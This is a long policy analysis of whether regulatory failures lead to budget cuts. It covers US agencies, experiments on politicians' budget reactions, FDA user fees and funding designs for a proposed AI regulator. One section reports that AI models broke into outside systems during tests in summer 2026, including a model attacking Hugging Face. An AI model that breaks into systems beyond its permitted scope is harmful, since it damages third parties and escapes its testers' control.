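CAISI is more like the CFPB and BIS, where the president's appointees changed what the agencies did regardless of their budgets. CAISI was easier to sideline than either because no law required anyone to use its work. A larger appropriation would fund more tests, but officials could ignore those results too.

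### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. If politicians punish testing bodies for failures, these incidents gave them an opportunity to do so.

Legislators' reaction was clearest at the July hearing, held just after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Obernolte told Kratsios that the incident "just underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission" and used it to argue for strengthening the office. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, had already supported giving CAISI $100 million a year.

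CAISI was also hard to blame, because the companies had been running the tests and it had no duty to supervise them. A regulator with the power to approve such tests would have had to explain why it had allowed them. Weak powers therefore give a testing body some protection from the loop, but also make it less useful.

Sympathy did not quickly lead to more funding. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration has not said how it will check that they comply. The American office's appropriation was still $10 million in November. AISI's funding does not seem to have changed much either, since the comparisons from July and November imply similar budgets.

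Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that if "some scary thing happens," there might be a lot of interest in suddenly strengthening CAISI. That would be the first half of Coffee's curve, in which regulation tightens after a crisis. The incidents may still have this effect, because Congress has not settled the 2027 budget. CAISI has published guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training and testing, according to NIST.

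## When failure brings cuts and when it brings money

Of the agencies described so far, only the IRS went through something close to the whole loop. The table applies the four test questions to eight cases. The CFPB and CAISI had no public failure before they lost money or staff, so they serve as a comparison.

| Case | Did funding fall in real terms? | Did those who cut it cite the failure? | Did capacity fall against workload? | Did an inquiry trace a later failure to missing capacity? |
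|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC after Enron | Rose sharply, then fell from 2005 | No | Yes, from 2005 | Only in small part (Madoff) |
| SEC after Madoff | No, it rose | Only to refuse a larger increase | More staff, but many new duties | No |
| IRS after the 2013 scandal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in part (telephone service) |
| FAA after the 737 MAX crashes | No sign of a cut | No | Safety staff barely grew | Not for the door plug |
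| Federal Reserve after Silicon Valley Bank | No cut by Congress | No | Supervision staff due to shrink by the end of 2026 | No |
| BIS after chip smuggling | No, it rose | No, they cited it to justify more money | Yes, because staff left | No, auditors mainly blamed supervision |
| CFPB | Yes, Congress lowered its cap | No failure to cite | Yes | In part (computer security) |
| CAISI | Yes, through flat funding | No failure to cite | Probably, as AI models advanced | No |

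Only the IRS has a yes in every column, and those answers need qualifying. Congress had begun to shrink the agency's budget before the scandal, and it ended the loop after one round by giving the telephone service more money. The scandal also differed from the other failures because the IRS had treated some citizens unfairly, while the other agencies had missed a danger. Congress did not cut any regulator's budget in real terms for missing a danger in these cases.

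These few famous cases are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common the loop is. Budget cuts are also common. *State of Decline* (2025), a report by the campaign group Environmental Integrity Project, counts 27 states that have cut the budgets of their environmental agencies. Texas cut its agency's funding by a third between 2010 and 2024, after adjusting for inflation, although its petrochemical industry was growing. If more than half of the states make such cuts, a cut that follows a failure is weak evidence that the agency was punished for it.

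Federal regulators as a group have done much better over the long run. *How Declining Budgets at U.S. Regulatory Agencies Could Improve Performance* (Peacock, 2016) reports that federal spending on regulation rose 18-fold in real terms between 1960 and 2015, while all federal spending rose about fivefold. Such growth would be unlikely if Congress usually answered failures with lasting cuts. But the early growth went largely to new agencies such as the EPA, so an older agency could have shrunk while the total rose.

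### How politicians react to bad results

Unlike historical cases, experiments let researchers separate the effect of a failure from everything else happening at the time, by giving bad news to some politicians at random and withholding it from others.

Nielsen and Baekgaard (2015), in *Performance Information, Blame Avoidance, and Politicians' Attitudes to Spending and Reform*, ran such an experiment with 844 city councillors in Denmark, where running public schools is one of a municipality's main tasks. They told some councillors, but not others, whether their municipality's average exam grade was in the best, middle or worst third of the country. The councillors then said whether they wanted to spend less, the same or more on schools, bearing in mind that this would affect what they could spend on other services. They also rated a proposal to merge two schools, which would save 4% to 8%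 of the schools' budget.

The experiment tested a theory called blame avoidance. It holds that voters notice bad services more than good ones, so politicians care more about escaping blame than earning credit, and spending more is an obvious way to look as if they are fixing a problem. Performance-based budgeting assumes the opposite, that politicians will take money away from poor performers. The claimed loop also depends on politicians making such cuts.

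Councillors became more willing to spend on their schools when they learned that the schools were among the worst, and also when they learned that the schools were among the best. Blame avoidance predicts only the first of these effects.

In *Rational Planning and Politicians' Attitudes to Spending and Reform*, George and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. They wrote to 5,462 councillors in 225 municipalities, and 1,484 took part. Exam grades were not readily available there, so they ranked municipalities by whether local children could find a primary school place without travelling elsewhere.

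| What councillors learned about their schools | Spending, Denmark | Spending, Flanders | Support for merger, Denmark | Support for merger, Flanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst third | More | More (weak evidence) | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Middle third | Less | More (weak evidence) | No clear effect | Less (weak evidence) |
| Best third | More | No clear effect | Less | Less (weak evidence) |

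More spending after bad news is the only spending result that appears in both countries. The Flemish evidence for it is weaker than researchers normally require: if the news had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time, and the usual standard is less than 5%. Bad news raised the odds of a Flemish councillor choosing a higher level of spending by an estimated 38%. But news of an average result raised them by 36%, so the councillors may have been reacting to any ranking below the top and not to failure in particular.

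Bad news did not make councillors in either country more supportive of merging schools. They leaned towards more money without reform, whereas Republicans such as Jo Ann Emerson wanted to withhold money from the SEC until it reformed. The comparison is loose, though, because merging schools is a way to save money and might not improve them.

*Negative media reporting and its effects on performance information use* (Lindermüller, Sohn and Hirsch, 2021) tested the effect of bad press on 74 master's students in Germany who had worked in the public sector for eight years on average. Each played a public manager advising a town on the budgets of its two hospitals. Both hospitals had improved, but one had improved less in patient satisfaction and in the number of patients it treated. Half the participants also read press quotes that criticized public hospitals.

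The participants proposed budgets on a scale from 1 (much less money than in previous years) to 7 (much more). Those who had not read the quotes gave the weaker hospital 3.65 on average and the stronger one 3.95. Those who had read them gave the weaker hospital 4.16 and the stronger one 3.97. Bad press therefore put the weaker hospital ahead, but if 4 means an unchanged budget, it only turned a slight cut into a roughly level budget.

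The researchers also used software that hid each performance figure until a participant moved the mouse over it. Participants who had read the quotes viewed the weaker hospital's figures for about 29 seconds, compared with 21 seconds in the other group. Both groups viewed the stronger hospital's figures for about 16 seconds. The study had only 74 participants, so the rise in total spending on the two hospitals could be due to chance, but there is better evidence that the weaker hospital benefited more.

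### Why schools are a poor guide to regulators

These experiments suggest that politicians don't naturally take money away from services that fail, but there are good reasons to expect them to treat a regulator differently.

When a school is short of money, parents notice and complain, and hardly anyone gains. But some of the firms a regulator oversees gain when it is short of money, because they face fewer inspections and smaller fines. Like the banks in Coffee's account, these firms are also better organized than the people the regulator protects.

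City councillors are also responsible for their own schools, so they would find it hard to blame anyone else for bad results. Members of Congress can blame the agency, as Romano points out. To avoid blame, they may hold an angry hearing instead of spending more, so the theory of blame avoidance can predict different behavior in the two settings.

Few councillors want schools to do less teaching, even if they disagree about how much to spend on them, whereas many legislators wanted the IRS and the CFPB to do less. A low ranking is also much milder than a scandal, and councillors can support higher spending in a survey without giving anything up.

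The IRS is a rough test of this reasoning because it both serves the public and enforces the law. Its telephone service, like the councillors' schools, got more money after it failed, but its enforcement budget did not recover comparably.

### Blame after a disaster

In The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Blame Game*, University of Pennsylvania law professor Cary Coglianese describes a familiar American pattern in which a company cuts corners, a disaster follows, and politicians and the public blame the regulatory system. His example is a Massachusetts pharmacy whose contaminated steroids caused an outbreak of fungal meningitis in 2012. The outbreak led to more than 675 reported cases and 44 deaths, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Drug Safety Regulation after the Meningitis Outbreak* (2013). At a hearing, a Republican congressman told the head of the Food and Drug Administration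 (FDA) that the outbreak was "a complete and utter failure" by the agency.

Blame of this kind does not have to lead to a cut. Coglianese observes that politicians usually conclude that the system failed, and then reorganize agencies or give them new powers. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, they blamed a structure that put drilling inspectors in the same agency as the people who collected oil taxes. After the meningitis outbreak, the FDA said its legal authority over such pharmacies was "fragmented" and "ambiguous". These changes help only if the structure or the law caused the failure. Coglianese thinks the cause is sometimes poor leadership, and sometimes just the risk that comes with drilling for oil or making drugs.

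He also warns that legislators cannot realistically tighten agencies' budgets and still expect them to find every risk among hundreds of thousands of businesses. This complaint about inconsistent expectations applies whether or not the budgets were cut as punishment.

Coglianese developed the argument with Christopher Carrigan of George Washington University in a book chapter, *Oversight in Hindsight* (2012). According to The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster* (2013), they argue that lawmakers often act on incomplete facts and use disasters to push projects that had lacked public support. Lawmakers also interpret a disaster through their existing views, so some see too little regulation and others see foolish government interference.

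If Carrigan and Coglianese are right, a failure does not itself determine whether an agency gains or loses money. Legislators who already want a stronger agency will take the failure as proof that it needs more staff, while those who want a weaker one will conclude that it wastes what it has. Legislators used Madoff's fraud to make both arguments within three years.

### What hearings achieve

Congress can press an agency to improve without changing its budget, for example by holding hearings. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein (2018) studied whether hearings work, using 14,431 problems reported at federal agencies between 1991 and 2012. The problems came from inspectors general's reports, GAO lists of agencies' top challenges, and editorials in The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. For each problem, Feinstein checked whether a committee held a hearing within a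 year and whether the same kind of problem appeared again at that agency in the year after that.

Feinstein paired each problem that led to a hearing with a similar one that did not. Committees may choose problems that are unusually easy or hard to fix, which would skew a simple comparison. The problems in each pair concerned the same subject and came from the same two-year Congress. Feinstein also matched them as closely as possible on other factors, such as press attention and the political distance between the agency, the committee and Congress.

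Problems still came back 33.3% of the time with a hearing, compared with 40.9% without one, a reduction of 18.5%. Feinstein estimates that hearings prevented about 47 problems a year from recurring. That is a useful effect for a method that leaves the agency's staff in place.

One of Feinstein's examples shows both outcomes. More than 100 people died in accidents involving faulty Firestone tires, and in 2000 Congress ordered the federal road safety agency to build a system for spotting such defects. The agency delayed, and members of a House subcommittee sharply criticized it at a hearing in February 2002. It finished the first part of the system later that year. Legislators at the hearing also complained that a rule on tire-pressure warnings was late. The agency issued the rule that June, but a court threw it out, and in September 2004 the agency was still working on a replacement.

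The pairing cannot account for how much a problem mattered to donors or interest groups, among other things. A problem can also disappear from reports and editorials because people lost interest in it. For the most politically prominent problems, the estimated reduction was 14.6%, but the evidence was too weak to rule out no effect. Publicized failures probably belong in that group, so the average may overstate the effect of a hearing after a scandal.

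Feinstein did not measure budgets, so the study cannot show how often a hearing led to a cut. But Congress criticizes agencies routinely, with a median of 221 critical hearings a year in House committees and 82 in the Senate. Feinstein suspects that agencies respond mainly because Congress could pass a law against them if they did not. If so, Congress needs to keep some power to punish, even if it rarely uses it.

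The committees that hold hearings on an agency's work often don't set its budget. The legal scholars Rena Steinzor and Sidney Shapiro consider this division harmful, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Bad Times for Good Government*. They describe a "hollowing out" of government, in which an agency keeps its responsibilities while the resources to fulfill them shrink.

### Do smaller budgets produce worse results?

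The loop also requires cuts to cause failures, and Nash and colleagues found very little research on whether they do. They discussed a chart by Terry Anderson, an advocate of free-market environmentalism, which showed American air getting steadily cleaner over three decades while the EPA's budget was flat or falling. Anderson concluded that Congress could cut the agency's budget without harming the environment.

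Nash and colleagues tested the idea in six states: Idaho, Indiana, Maryland, New Jersey, Ohio and Pennsylvania. For each year from 2005 to 2013, they compared the change in the state agency's spending on air pollution with the change in fine particles in the air, allowing for growth in the state's economy. More spending went with slightly cleaner air, but chance could easily explain the link. They found no significant link for other pollutants either.

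This is weak support for Anderson. The study had only 54 observations, and most changes in funding were small. Pollution also depends on the weather, the price of natural gas and lawsuits by private groups. The researchers stress that failing to find a link does not prove there is none.

Average air pollution is also a poor proxy for the failures in this history. A power station that has installed filters can keep running them for years after an inspector leaves. But one unread safety document can contribute to an air crash, and an annual average would miss that risk because an agency might go a long time without a crash even after one has become much more likely.

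Other researchers have looked at agencies' work rather than its results. In *The effectiveness-equity tradeoff when resources decline*, Park and Liang studied how state agencies enforced the Clean Air Act between 2012 and 2019. They found that staff cuts reduced inspections and penalties more than spending cuts did. They suggest that this is because agencies cannot easily replace what experienced employees know about the job and the organization.

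Agencies also adapted better to losing money than to losing people. As spending cuts grew deeper, agencies shifted inspections from places with few violations to places with many. Park and Liang found little or no such shift after staff cuts. Apparently, an agency with less money can still choose its priorities, but it needs experienced people to carry them out. In early 2026, BIS had a larger budget but fewer experienced people.

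It is hard to tell whether staff cuts cause fewer inspections, because a state that wants less enforcement may reduce both. Choi and Lee (2024), in *Diminishing Regulatory Capacity and Corporate Political Disengagement*, avoided this problem by studying unexpected staff shortages. They compared the number of funded posts at 19 state environmental agencies with the number of people working there between 2000 and 2019. The gap often reflected local staffing problems, such as employees in North Carolina and Wyoming leaving over low pay.

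A shortage of 38 people, in agencies that averaged about 1,000 posts, led to about 2.3% fewer state inspections of firms that handle toxic chemicals. Federal inspections of those firms also fell slightly, so the EPA did not fill the gap. The number of state enforcement actions did not change significantly.

Inspections thus fell by less than staffing, which fell by about 3.8%. If the same ratio held for larger losses, an agency that lost a fifth of its staff would carry out about 12% fewer inspections. The ratio may not hold, since an agency can cover for a few absent employees more easily than for a whole missing team. The CFPB closed a far larger share of its examinations than its staff losses would imply at this ratio, which fits the evidence that its leaders chose to do less.

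Choi and Lee also found that firms gave about 2% less in campaign contributions to state legislators when the agency was unexpectedly short of staff. This is probably because firms need less political help when they expect fewer inspections. The drop in contributions could slow the loop a little, because a weakened regulator would face less pressure from industry. But firms can lobby in other ways, and the study did not test whether their contributions affected the agency's next budget.

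These studies support the claim that losing staff means fewer inspections, but they provide much less evidence on how many more failures result. None of them traces a cut through to a disaster.

### Can scarcity improve an agency?

Peacock, of George Washington University, argues that a tighter budget can make a regulator work better. His main evidence is a review by the innovation researcher Uri Neren and colleagues, who collected 162 methods of innovation and concluded from those with solid data that scarcity was the most important spur to creative problem-solving. An agency with plenty of money may keep an outdated procedure because nothing forces it to look for a better one.

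Peacock criticizes "mindless austerity", by which he means temporary measures across a whole agency, such as hiring freezes and travel bans. He wants managers instead to treat scarcity as permanent and redesign the work with their staff.

The closest evidence from government is less encouraging. Peacock describes a survey by Harvard's Steven Kelman of about 1,600 federal purchasing staff during the job cuts of the 1990s. The threat of losing their jobs made employees look for solutions, especially when they felt they had some control over what happened. But many were angry because they thought the government had broken an unwritten promise to keep loyal workers, and their anger undermined the reforms. Kelman concluded that the evidence did not support using a crisis to bring about change in government. Peacock accepts that the overall effect of budget cuts is unclear.

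Neren's evidence also applies poorly to regulators. Inventors who work under tight limits can drop a bad idea, and customers soon show them which ideas are good, but a regulator may not learn for years that its cheaper method misses dangers. FAA inspectors who replace a visit with video may have found a clever way to save money, or they may miss a fault they would have seen in person.

The government's 2025 resignation offers came close to the kind of austerity Peacock warns against, because the people who accepted did not necessarily hold the least useful jobs. If scarcity can improve an agency, it is more likely to do so when managers decide which work to stop before deciding which people to lose.

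### What separates the cases

Party control, organized opponents, new duties and the kind of harm help explain why some failures brought money and others brought cuts. These conditions often occurred together, so eight cases are too few to show how much each one mattered.

Party control clearly affected the budgets of the SEC and the IRS, which a Republican House resisted and a Democratic Senate partly protected, but both parties backed the increase for BIS. Party control can also lead to cuts without a new failure, as it did with the CFPB's cap and the IRS's multi-year money. A failure makes cuts easier to defend, and it probably made the IRS's cuts deeper.

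A failure is more dangerous for an agency when organized opponents can use it. Conservative groups were among the victims of the IRS's screening, and many of their allies in Congress already wanted a smaller agency. The SEC was asking for staff to carry out Dodd-Frank while Republicans and much of the financial industry were still fighting the law.

The companies that the FAA and BIS regulate have a reason to support the agencies' budgets. Boeing cannot sell a new aircraft model until the FAA approves it, and a chip company cannot export a restricted chip until BIS approves the export. These firms may want lighter rules, but they lose sales when an agency has too few people to process their applications. Chip smugglers would gain most from a weaker BIS, but they cannot openly lobby for one.

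New duties help an agency ask for money, but they also use up that money. Kaplaner, Knill and Steinebach (2024), in *Bureaucratic Overload and Policy Triage*, studied the Acid Rain Program, an American scheme to reduce air pollution, and argue that an agency given new tasks but no additional capacity moves resources from its old tasks to the new ones. The SEC faced this pressure after Dodd-Frank, as did BIS as its list of trade investigations grew. A rising budget can therefore hide a decline in the agency's existing work.

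The kind of harm seems to affect the size of the response and where the money goes. Congress provided money for problems that annoy voters directly, such as delayed flights and unanswered calls, but authorized far less for checking aircraft designs, even after two fatal crashes.

Whether the agency did the harm itself also matters. Hiring more inspectors is a natural remedy when a regulator misses a danger, and critics who want fewer have to explain why that would work better. But if the agency mistreats people or seems to go too far, shrinking it can look like the remedy. The House made that argument against the IRS in 2013, and many Republicans saw the CFPB the same way.

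## How an AI regulator could be paid for

Three major bills before Congress would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the powers each would create and when those powers would start. But a law can let a regulator block a dangerous model and still leave it with 22 employees, about as many as CAISI's 2026 appropriation could support. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a testing requirement binds only as far as CAISI's capacity allows.

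There are six main ways to pay for a regulator, and someone can stop the money in each.

| Design | Where the money comes from | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Treasury, a year at a time | Either chamber of Congress, by not agreeing to a bill, or the president, with a veto |
| Multi-year appropriation | Treasury, several years at a time | Congress, by passing a law to take the money back |
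| Fees that Congress must approve | AI developers | Congress, or a developer that refuses to pay |
| Self-budgeting | Usually the regulated firms | The regulator's own head, or Congress by law |
| Keeping fines | Firms that break the rules | Firms, by obeying the rules or winning in court |
| Supporting foundation | Donors | Any donor |

None of these designs stops a president's appointees from shrinking the staff, as the CFPB and the bank supervisors found.

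### Appropriations for one year or several

Taxpayers fund an annual appropriation, so the companies the regulator inspects have no control over its income. Legislators can also attach conditions to the money. But Congress can hold the regulator back by doing nothing, and a stopgap funding bill could delay a new regulator's first hires by months.

Congress can reduce this risk by appropriating money a year ahead, as it has done for most veterans' health care for more than a decade. It can also let an agency keep its money until it is spent, which removes the rush to use it by the end of September. Giving a regulator three years' money at once is harder, because the full amount counts against the subcommittee's ceiling in the first year. If the regulator needs $100 million a year, that is $300 million, which leaves less for other programs. A later Congress can still take back unspent money,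 as happened to the IRS.

The Commerce Department could also find money without Congress. IFP suggests using NIST's main research account, which holds about $1.1 billion, roughly 70% of it flexible. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to the $84 million that IFP recommends would take about 9% of the flexible money. The department also has a fund for one-time expenses, typically tens of millions of dollars a year, and other agencies could pay CAISI for tests. Money from these sources could arrive quickly, but the officials who provide it could withdraw it just as quickly. NIST's laboratories would also lose whatever CAISI gained from the research account.

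### How the drug regulator charges drug companies

The FDA provides the best-known American model for charging developers. In the early 1990s, drug companies commonly waited about two years for the agency to decide on a new drug. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge the companies and hire reviewers with the money. In return, the FDA accepted deadlines. It now aims to review 90% of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them, and 90% of priority applications within six.

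The fees averaged $66 million a year from 1993 to 1997 and $820 million a year from 2013 to 2017, according to *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018* (Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2020). By 2017 the fees paid about 80% of the salaries of the people who review new drugs.

The law sets a base amount for the FDA to collect in fees from drug companies, and the agency adjusts it each year for inflation, expected workload and the size of its reserve. A fifth of the total comes from companies that submit applications, and the rest comes from annual fees on drugs already on the market. In fiscal year 2025 an application with clinical data cost about $4.3 million, and the annual fee was about $404,000 per product. Because most of the income comes from the annual fees, a year with few applications reduces the agency's revenue only slightly.

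Congress keeps control of the fees. The FDA can collect them only to the extent that an appropriation allows, so during a shutdown it can't accept new applications that require a fee. The fee program also expires every five years, next in September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over what the fees will pay for and which deadlines the agency will meet.

Drug companies did not want to pay for work that taxpayers had been funding, so the law includes an appropriation floor. The FDA must refund the fees unless Congress appropriates at least as much for the agency's salaries and expenses, not counting fees, as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. A second rule requires the FDA to spend a minimum amount of its appropriated money on drug review.

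Suppose the floor is $100 million and the fees bring in $60 million. If Congress appropriates $100 million, the agency has $160 million. If Congress appropriates $99 million, the agency loses the fees and has only $99 million. A $1 million cut would therefore cost the agency $61 million, which gives legislators a strong reason not to replace public money with fees.

The FDA's appropriations have grown much faster than inflation since 1997, so Congress could now cut them substantially before reaching the inflation-adjusted floor. GAO reported in 2002 that the FDA had reduced staffing for its other work, partly because the spending rule required it to keep up spending on drug review while it also covered pay raises that Congress had not fully funded.

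An appropriation floor could backfire for an AI regulator. It deters cuts by legislators who want the agency's work done, but a legislator who wants to close the agency could use it to remove $61 million by cutting $1 million. The drug industry would fight such a cut because, like Boeing, it needs its regulator's approval for new products. AI developers might also fight it if they needed approval to release a model, but if the regulator only inspected them, they might welcome the refund. A safer rule would reduce the fees in proportion to any shortfall in the appropriation instead of canceling them all.

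### Did the fees make drugs less safe?

GAO found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, attributed the improvement to larger staff numbers, regardless of how the staff were funded. On this evidence, Congress could have achieved the same speed by paying for the extra staff with taxpayers' money.

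The evidence on safety is mixed. GAO found that companies later withdrew, for safety reasons, about 3.1% of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. Withdrawals are rare, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance, and GAO found that the difference depended heavily on the years compared.

The deadlines may have done more harm than the fees. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were considerably more likely than drugs approved at other times to be withdrawn later or to need a serious new warning. One explanation is that reviewers with unanswered questions approved drugs to avoid missing the deadline. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and the researchers defended their overall finding.

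Faster approval also helps patients who need a new drug. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that quicker access under the fee program saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even on an extreme assumption, the estimated loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was about 56,000 years. This suggests that the fee program was worthwhile overall, although the estimate leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

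That balance may not be right for AI. People who are already ill can die waiting for a delayed drug, whereas a month's delay to a new model usually costs its developer money and inconveniences its users. A dangerous model could also harm people who never chose to use it. An AI regulator with a deadline should therefore be able to extend it when a test raises a serious question, without losing fee income.

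For the first ten years of drug fees, the FDA could not use them to monitor drugs already on the market. It gained a limited power to do so in 2002, and Congress removed most of the limits in 2007. An AI law could allow this use of fees from the start. AI models need such monitoring at least as much as drugs do, since users keep finding new uses for them after release.

### A $100 million regulator and five developers

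Thousands of banks share the cost of bank supervisors, but the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five companies that build the most advanced AI models. Suppose a regulator recovers its whole $100 million budget from five developers. It spends $60 million on work whose cost doesn't depend on the number of models, such as designing tests and running secure computers, and $40 million on testing 20 models a year at $2 million each.

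| Developer | Yearly AI revenue | Models tested | Equal shares | Share by revenue | Share by models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | 6 | $20 million | $40 million | $30 million |
| B | $30 billion | 5 | $20 million | $30 million | $25 million |
| C | $20 billion | 4 | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| D | $8 billion | 3 | $20 million | $8 million | $15 million |
| E | $2 billion | 2 | $20 million | $2 million | $10 million |
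| Total | $100 billion | 20 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |

Equal shares would cost E 1% of its revenue and A only 0.05%, which favors the larger companies. If the regulator splits the bill in proportion to revenue, each company pays 0.1% of its revenue. That seems fairest, but A and B then provide 70% of the budget. Revenue from AI is also hard to measure when a company builds AI into its search engine or office software instead of selling it separately.

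Now suppose B stops building advanced models. The regulator has five fewer models to test, so its costs fall from $100 million to $90 million. But at the old rate of 0.1% of revenue, the remaining four companies pay only $70 million. To close the $20 million gap, the regulator must either raise their bills by 29% or cut its work. At the cost per employee derived from IFP's figures, cutting $20 million would mean losing about 44 people. If A bought B instead, the levy would still raise $100 million, but A would pay 70% of it.

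The regulator would be worse off if B stayed in business and refused to pay, because it would lose $30 million a year and still have to test B's five models. A reserve of $25 million would cover the missing payments for ten months, but a lawsuit may take longer. B could also time its refusal for when the regulator is making a decision on one of B's models.

A penalty for late payment needs to be large to prevent this. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would fine a developer $10,000 for each day it is late paying a registration fee, which is much smaller than B's levy. The same fine for late payment of the levy would come to $3.65 million a year, about 12% of what B owes. B would still owe the levy, but a company with $30 billion in revenue might accept the fine to put pressure on its regulator. The bill would also bar a developer from operating its models until it has paid. That threat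 is much stronger in principle, but officials may hesitate to shut down a product that millions of people use because of a late payment. Collecting the levy a year in advance would give the regulator more time to respond.

The regulator would be less exposed if taxpayers covered the $60 million of fixed costs and the developers paid only the $40 million for testing. If the levy were still divided by revenue, B's refusal would cost the regulator $12 million, or 12% of its budget instead of 30%. A floor on taxpayer funding could prevent Congress from later shifting the public share to the companies.

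The levy could be a fixed sum or vary with the regulator's workload. If the number of models doubles to 40, the regulator's costs rise to $140 million. A fixed levy of $100 million would still pay for only 20 tests, and raising it with inflation wouldn't cover the extra tests, because inflation measures only prices. The regulator would have to skip half the models or spend half as much on testing each one. A levy tied to workload would rise to $140 million and cover all 40 tests.

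But tying the levy to workload would let a developer save money by calling a new model a minor update, and let the regulator raise its income by demanding tests it doesn't need. In a year with only ten new models, the levy would fall to $80 million, and the regulator might have to dismiss specialists it would want back a year later. Averaging the workload over three years would make the regulator's income steadier. An outside body such as GAO could check how the regulator counts models and whether better testing software has made each test cheaper.

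### Fines and donations

If a regulator keeps the fines it collects, its income depends on companies breaking the rules and can vary widely from year to year, as BIS's penalties have. The government's Crime Victims Fund, which uses federal criminal fines to pay for services to victims, received about $6.6 billion in fiscal year 2017 and about $445 million the next year.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* says the committee remains worried about the fund's health. It directs the Justice Department to keep telling its lawyers they can send fines and penalties there. Victims deserve stable services, but the instruction shows how funding a program with fines can create pressure to seek more of them.

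Fines would vary even more for a regulator that oversees five companies. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer that violates an emergency order could owe up to $10 million a day. A 30-day violation could therefore fund a regulator with a $100 million annual budget for three years, and then there might be no fines for years. The bill has no clause letting the regulator keep the money, which seems wise because a regulator should not depend on violations to pay its staff.

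Donations are a smaller source of funding. IFP supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a nonprofit foundation to raise money for NIST from industry, philanthropies and others. The foundation could pay for fellowships and joint projects with companies, which federal rules make difficult. IFP accepts that CAISI would still need appropriations for its core work.

A foundation can protect an agency from some pressures but expose it to others. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health ended a $100 million study of moderate drinking. Alcohol companies had agreed to pay for most of it through the institutes' supporting foundation. An internal review found that staff had courted the companies and that the study's design was biased towards finding a benefit.

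An AI developer could likewise offer to fund research only on the risks it finds least troublesome. Even a philanthropy's gifts could be a problem if its money came from shares in an AI company. Collin Burns reportedly lost the top job at CAISI for having worked at Anthropic, and opponents of the office could use a donor's ties against it too. A foundation could reduce the danger by refusing gifts from companies that the regulator tests and disclosing all the others.

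### Funding clauses in laws and bills

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote a discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which combines several of these designs. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, and any money Congress appropriated would remain available until spent. It would also let the Commerce Department pay technical experts up to the vice president's salary, which would make it easier to hire them with that money.

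The draft's fee clause would let CAISI's director charge large frontier developers and the private organizations that CAISI licenses to assess them. Large frontier developers are companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power. CAISI could spend the fees without an appropriation, so it would be close to self-budgeting.

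Several people could still stop or reduce that income:

- The director "may" charge fees but does not have to, so a hostile director could set them at zero.
- The director must set the fees through a formal rule, which takes time and which developers can challenge in court.
- The whole section expires three years after it becomes law, so the fees would end unless Congress renewed them.

The fees also cannot exceed CAISI's costs, which would make it hard to build a reserve. The draft sets no minimum appropriation, and the fees could recover nearly all of CAISI's costs, so appropriators could provide nothing and tell the director to charge the companies instead. Developers could fairly complain that the fees can pay for all 27 duties the draft gives CAISI, including drawing up a list of occupations that deserve more training.

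The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which followed in July, is much less generous. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the bill. Its fees cover only the cost of registering developers and publishing their names, and no clause lets the regulator spend them without an appropriation. Congress could still appropriate money for the regulator, but the bill doesn't authorize a particular sum or indicate how much the regulator would need.

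Within 180 days, the regulator would have to write minimum rules for developers' safety plans and a licensing system for private assessors. After that, if five companies were large enough to fall under all the requirements, it would receive at least ten assessments, five compliance audits and normally 20 risk summaries a year. It would also have to review every incident report from a developer. Developers would hire the assessors, so the public would not pay for most of the testing, but the regulator would still need staff who could recognize a poor assessment.

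Trahan published a summary of a revised version on November 19, according to Targeted News Service, so these terms may change.

New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI puts its oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. That department recovers its operating costs from the banks and insurers it supervises, although the state legislature must still appropriate the money. The same method would suit an office that oversees a few rich developers.

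Congress can override the law that a state office enforces, a threat that a federal office does not face. The Great American AI Act draft would impose a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A state office paid for by developers would struggle to justify its charges during those years. The three newer federal bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

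Hashim and colleagues do not discuss how the MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would fund the regulator, but the two designs imply different costs. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, but private organizations would do the assessments, so the regulator could be fairly small. Any staff shortage would delay releases, however, and developers might demand deadlines like those the drug industry won.

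The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. At the rate based on IFP's figures, ten evaluators at each of five developers would cost about $23 million a year, not counting staff in the regulator's own office. That is more than twice CAISI's 2026 appropriation. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with so few developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry of assessors. This is plausible only if the government can recruit the evaluators.

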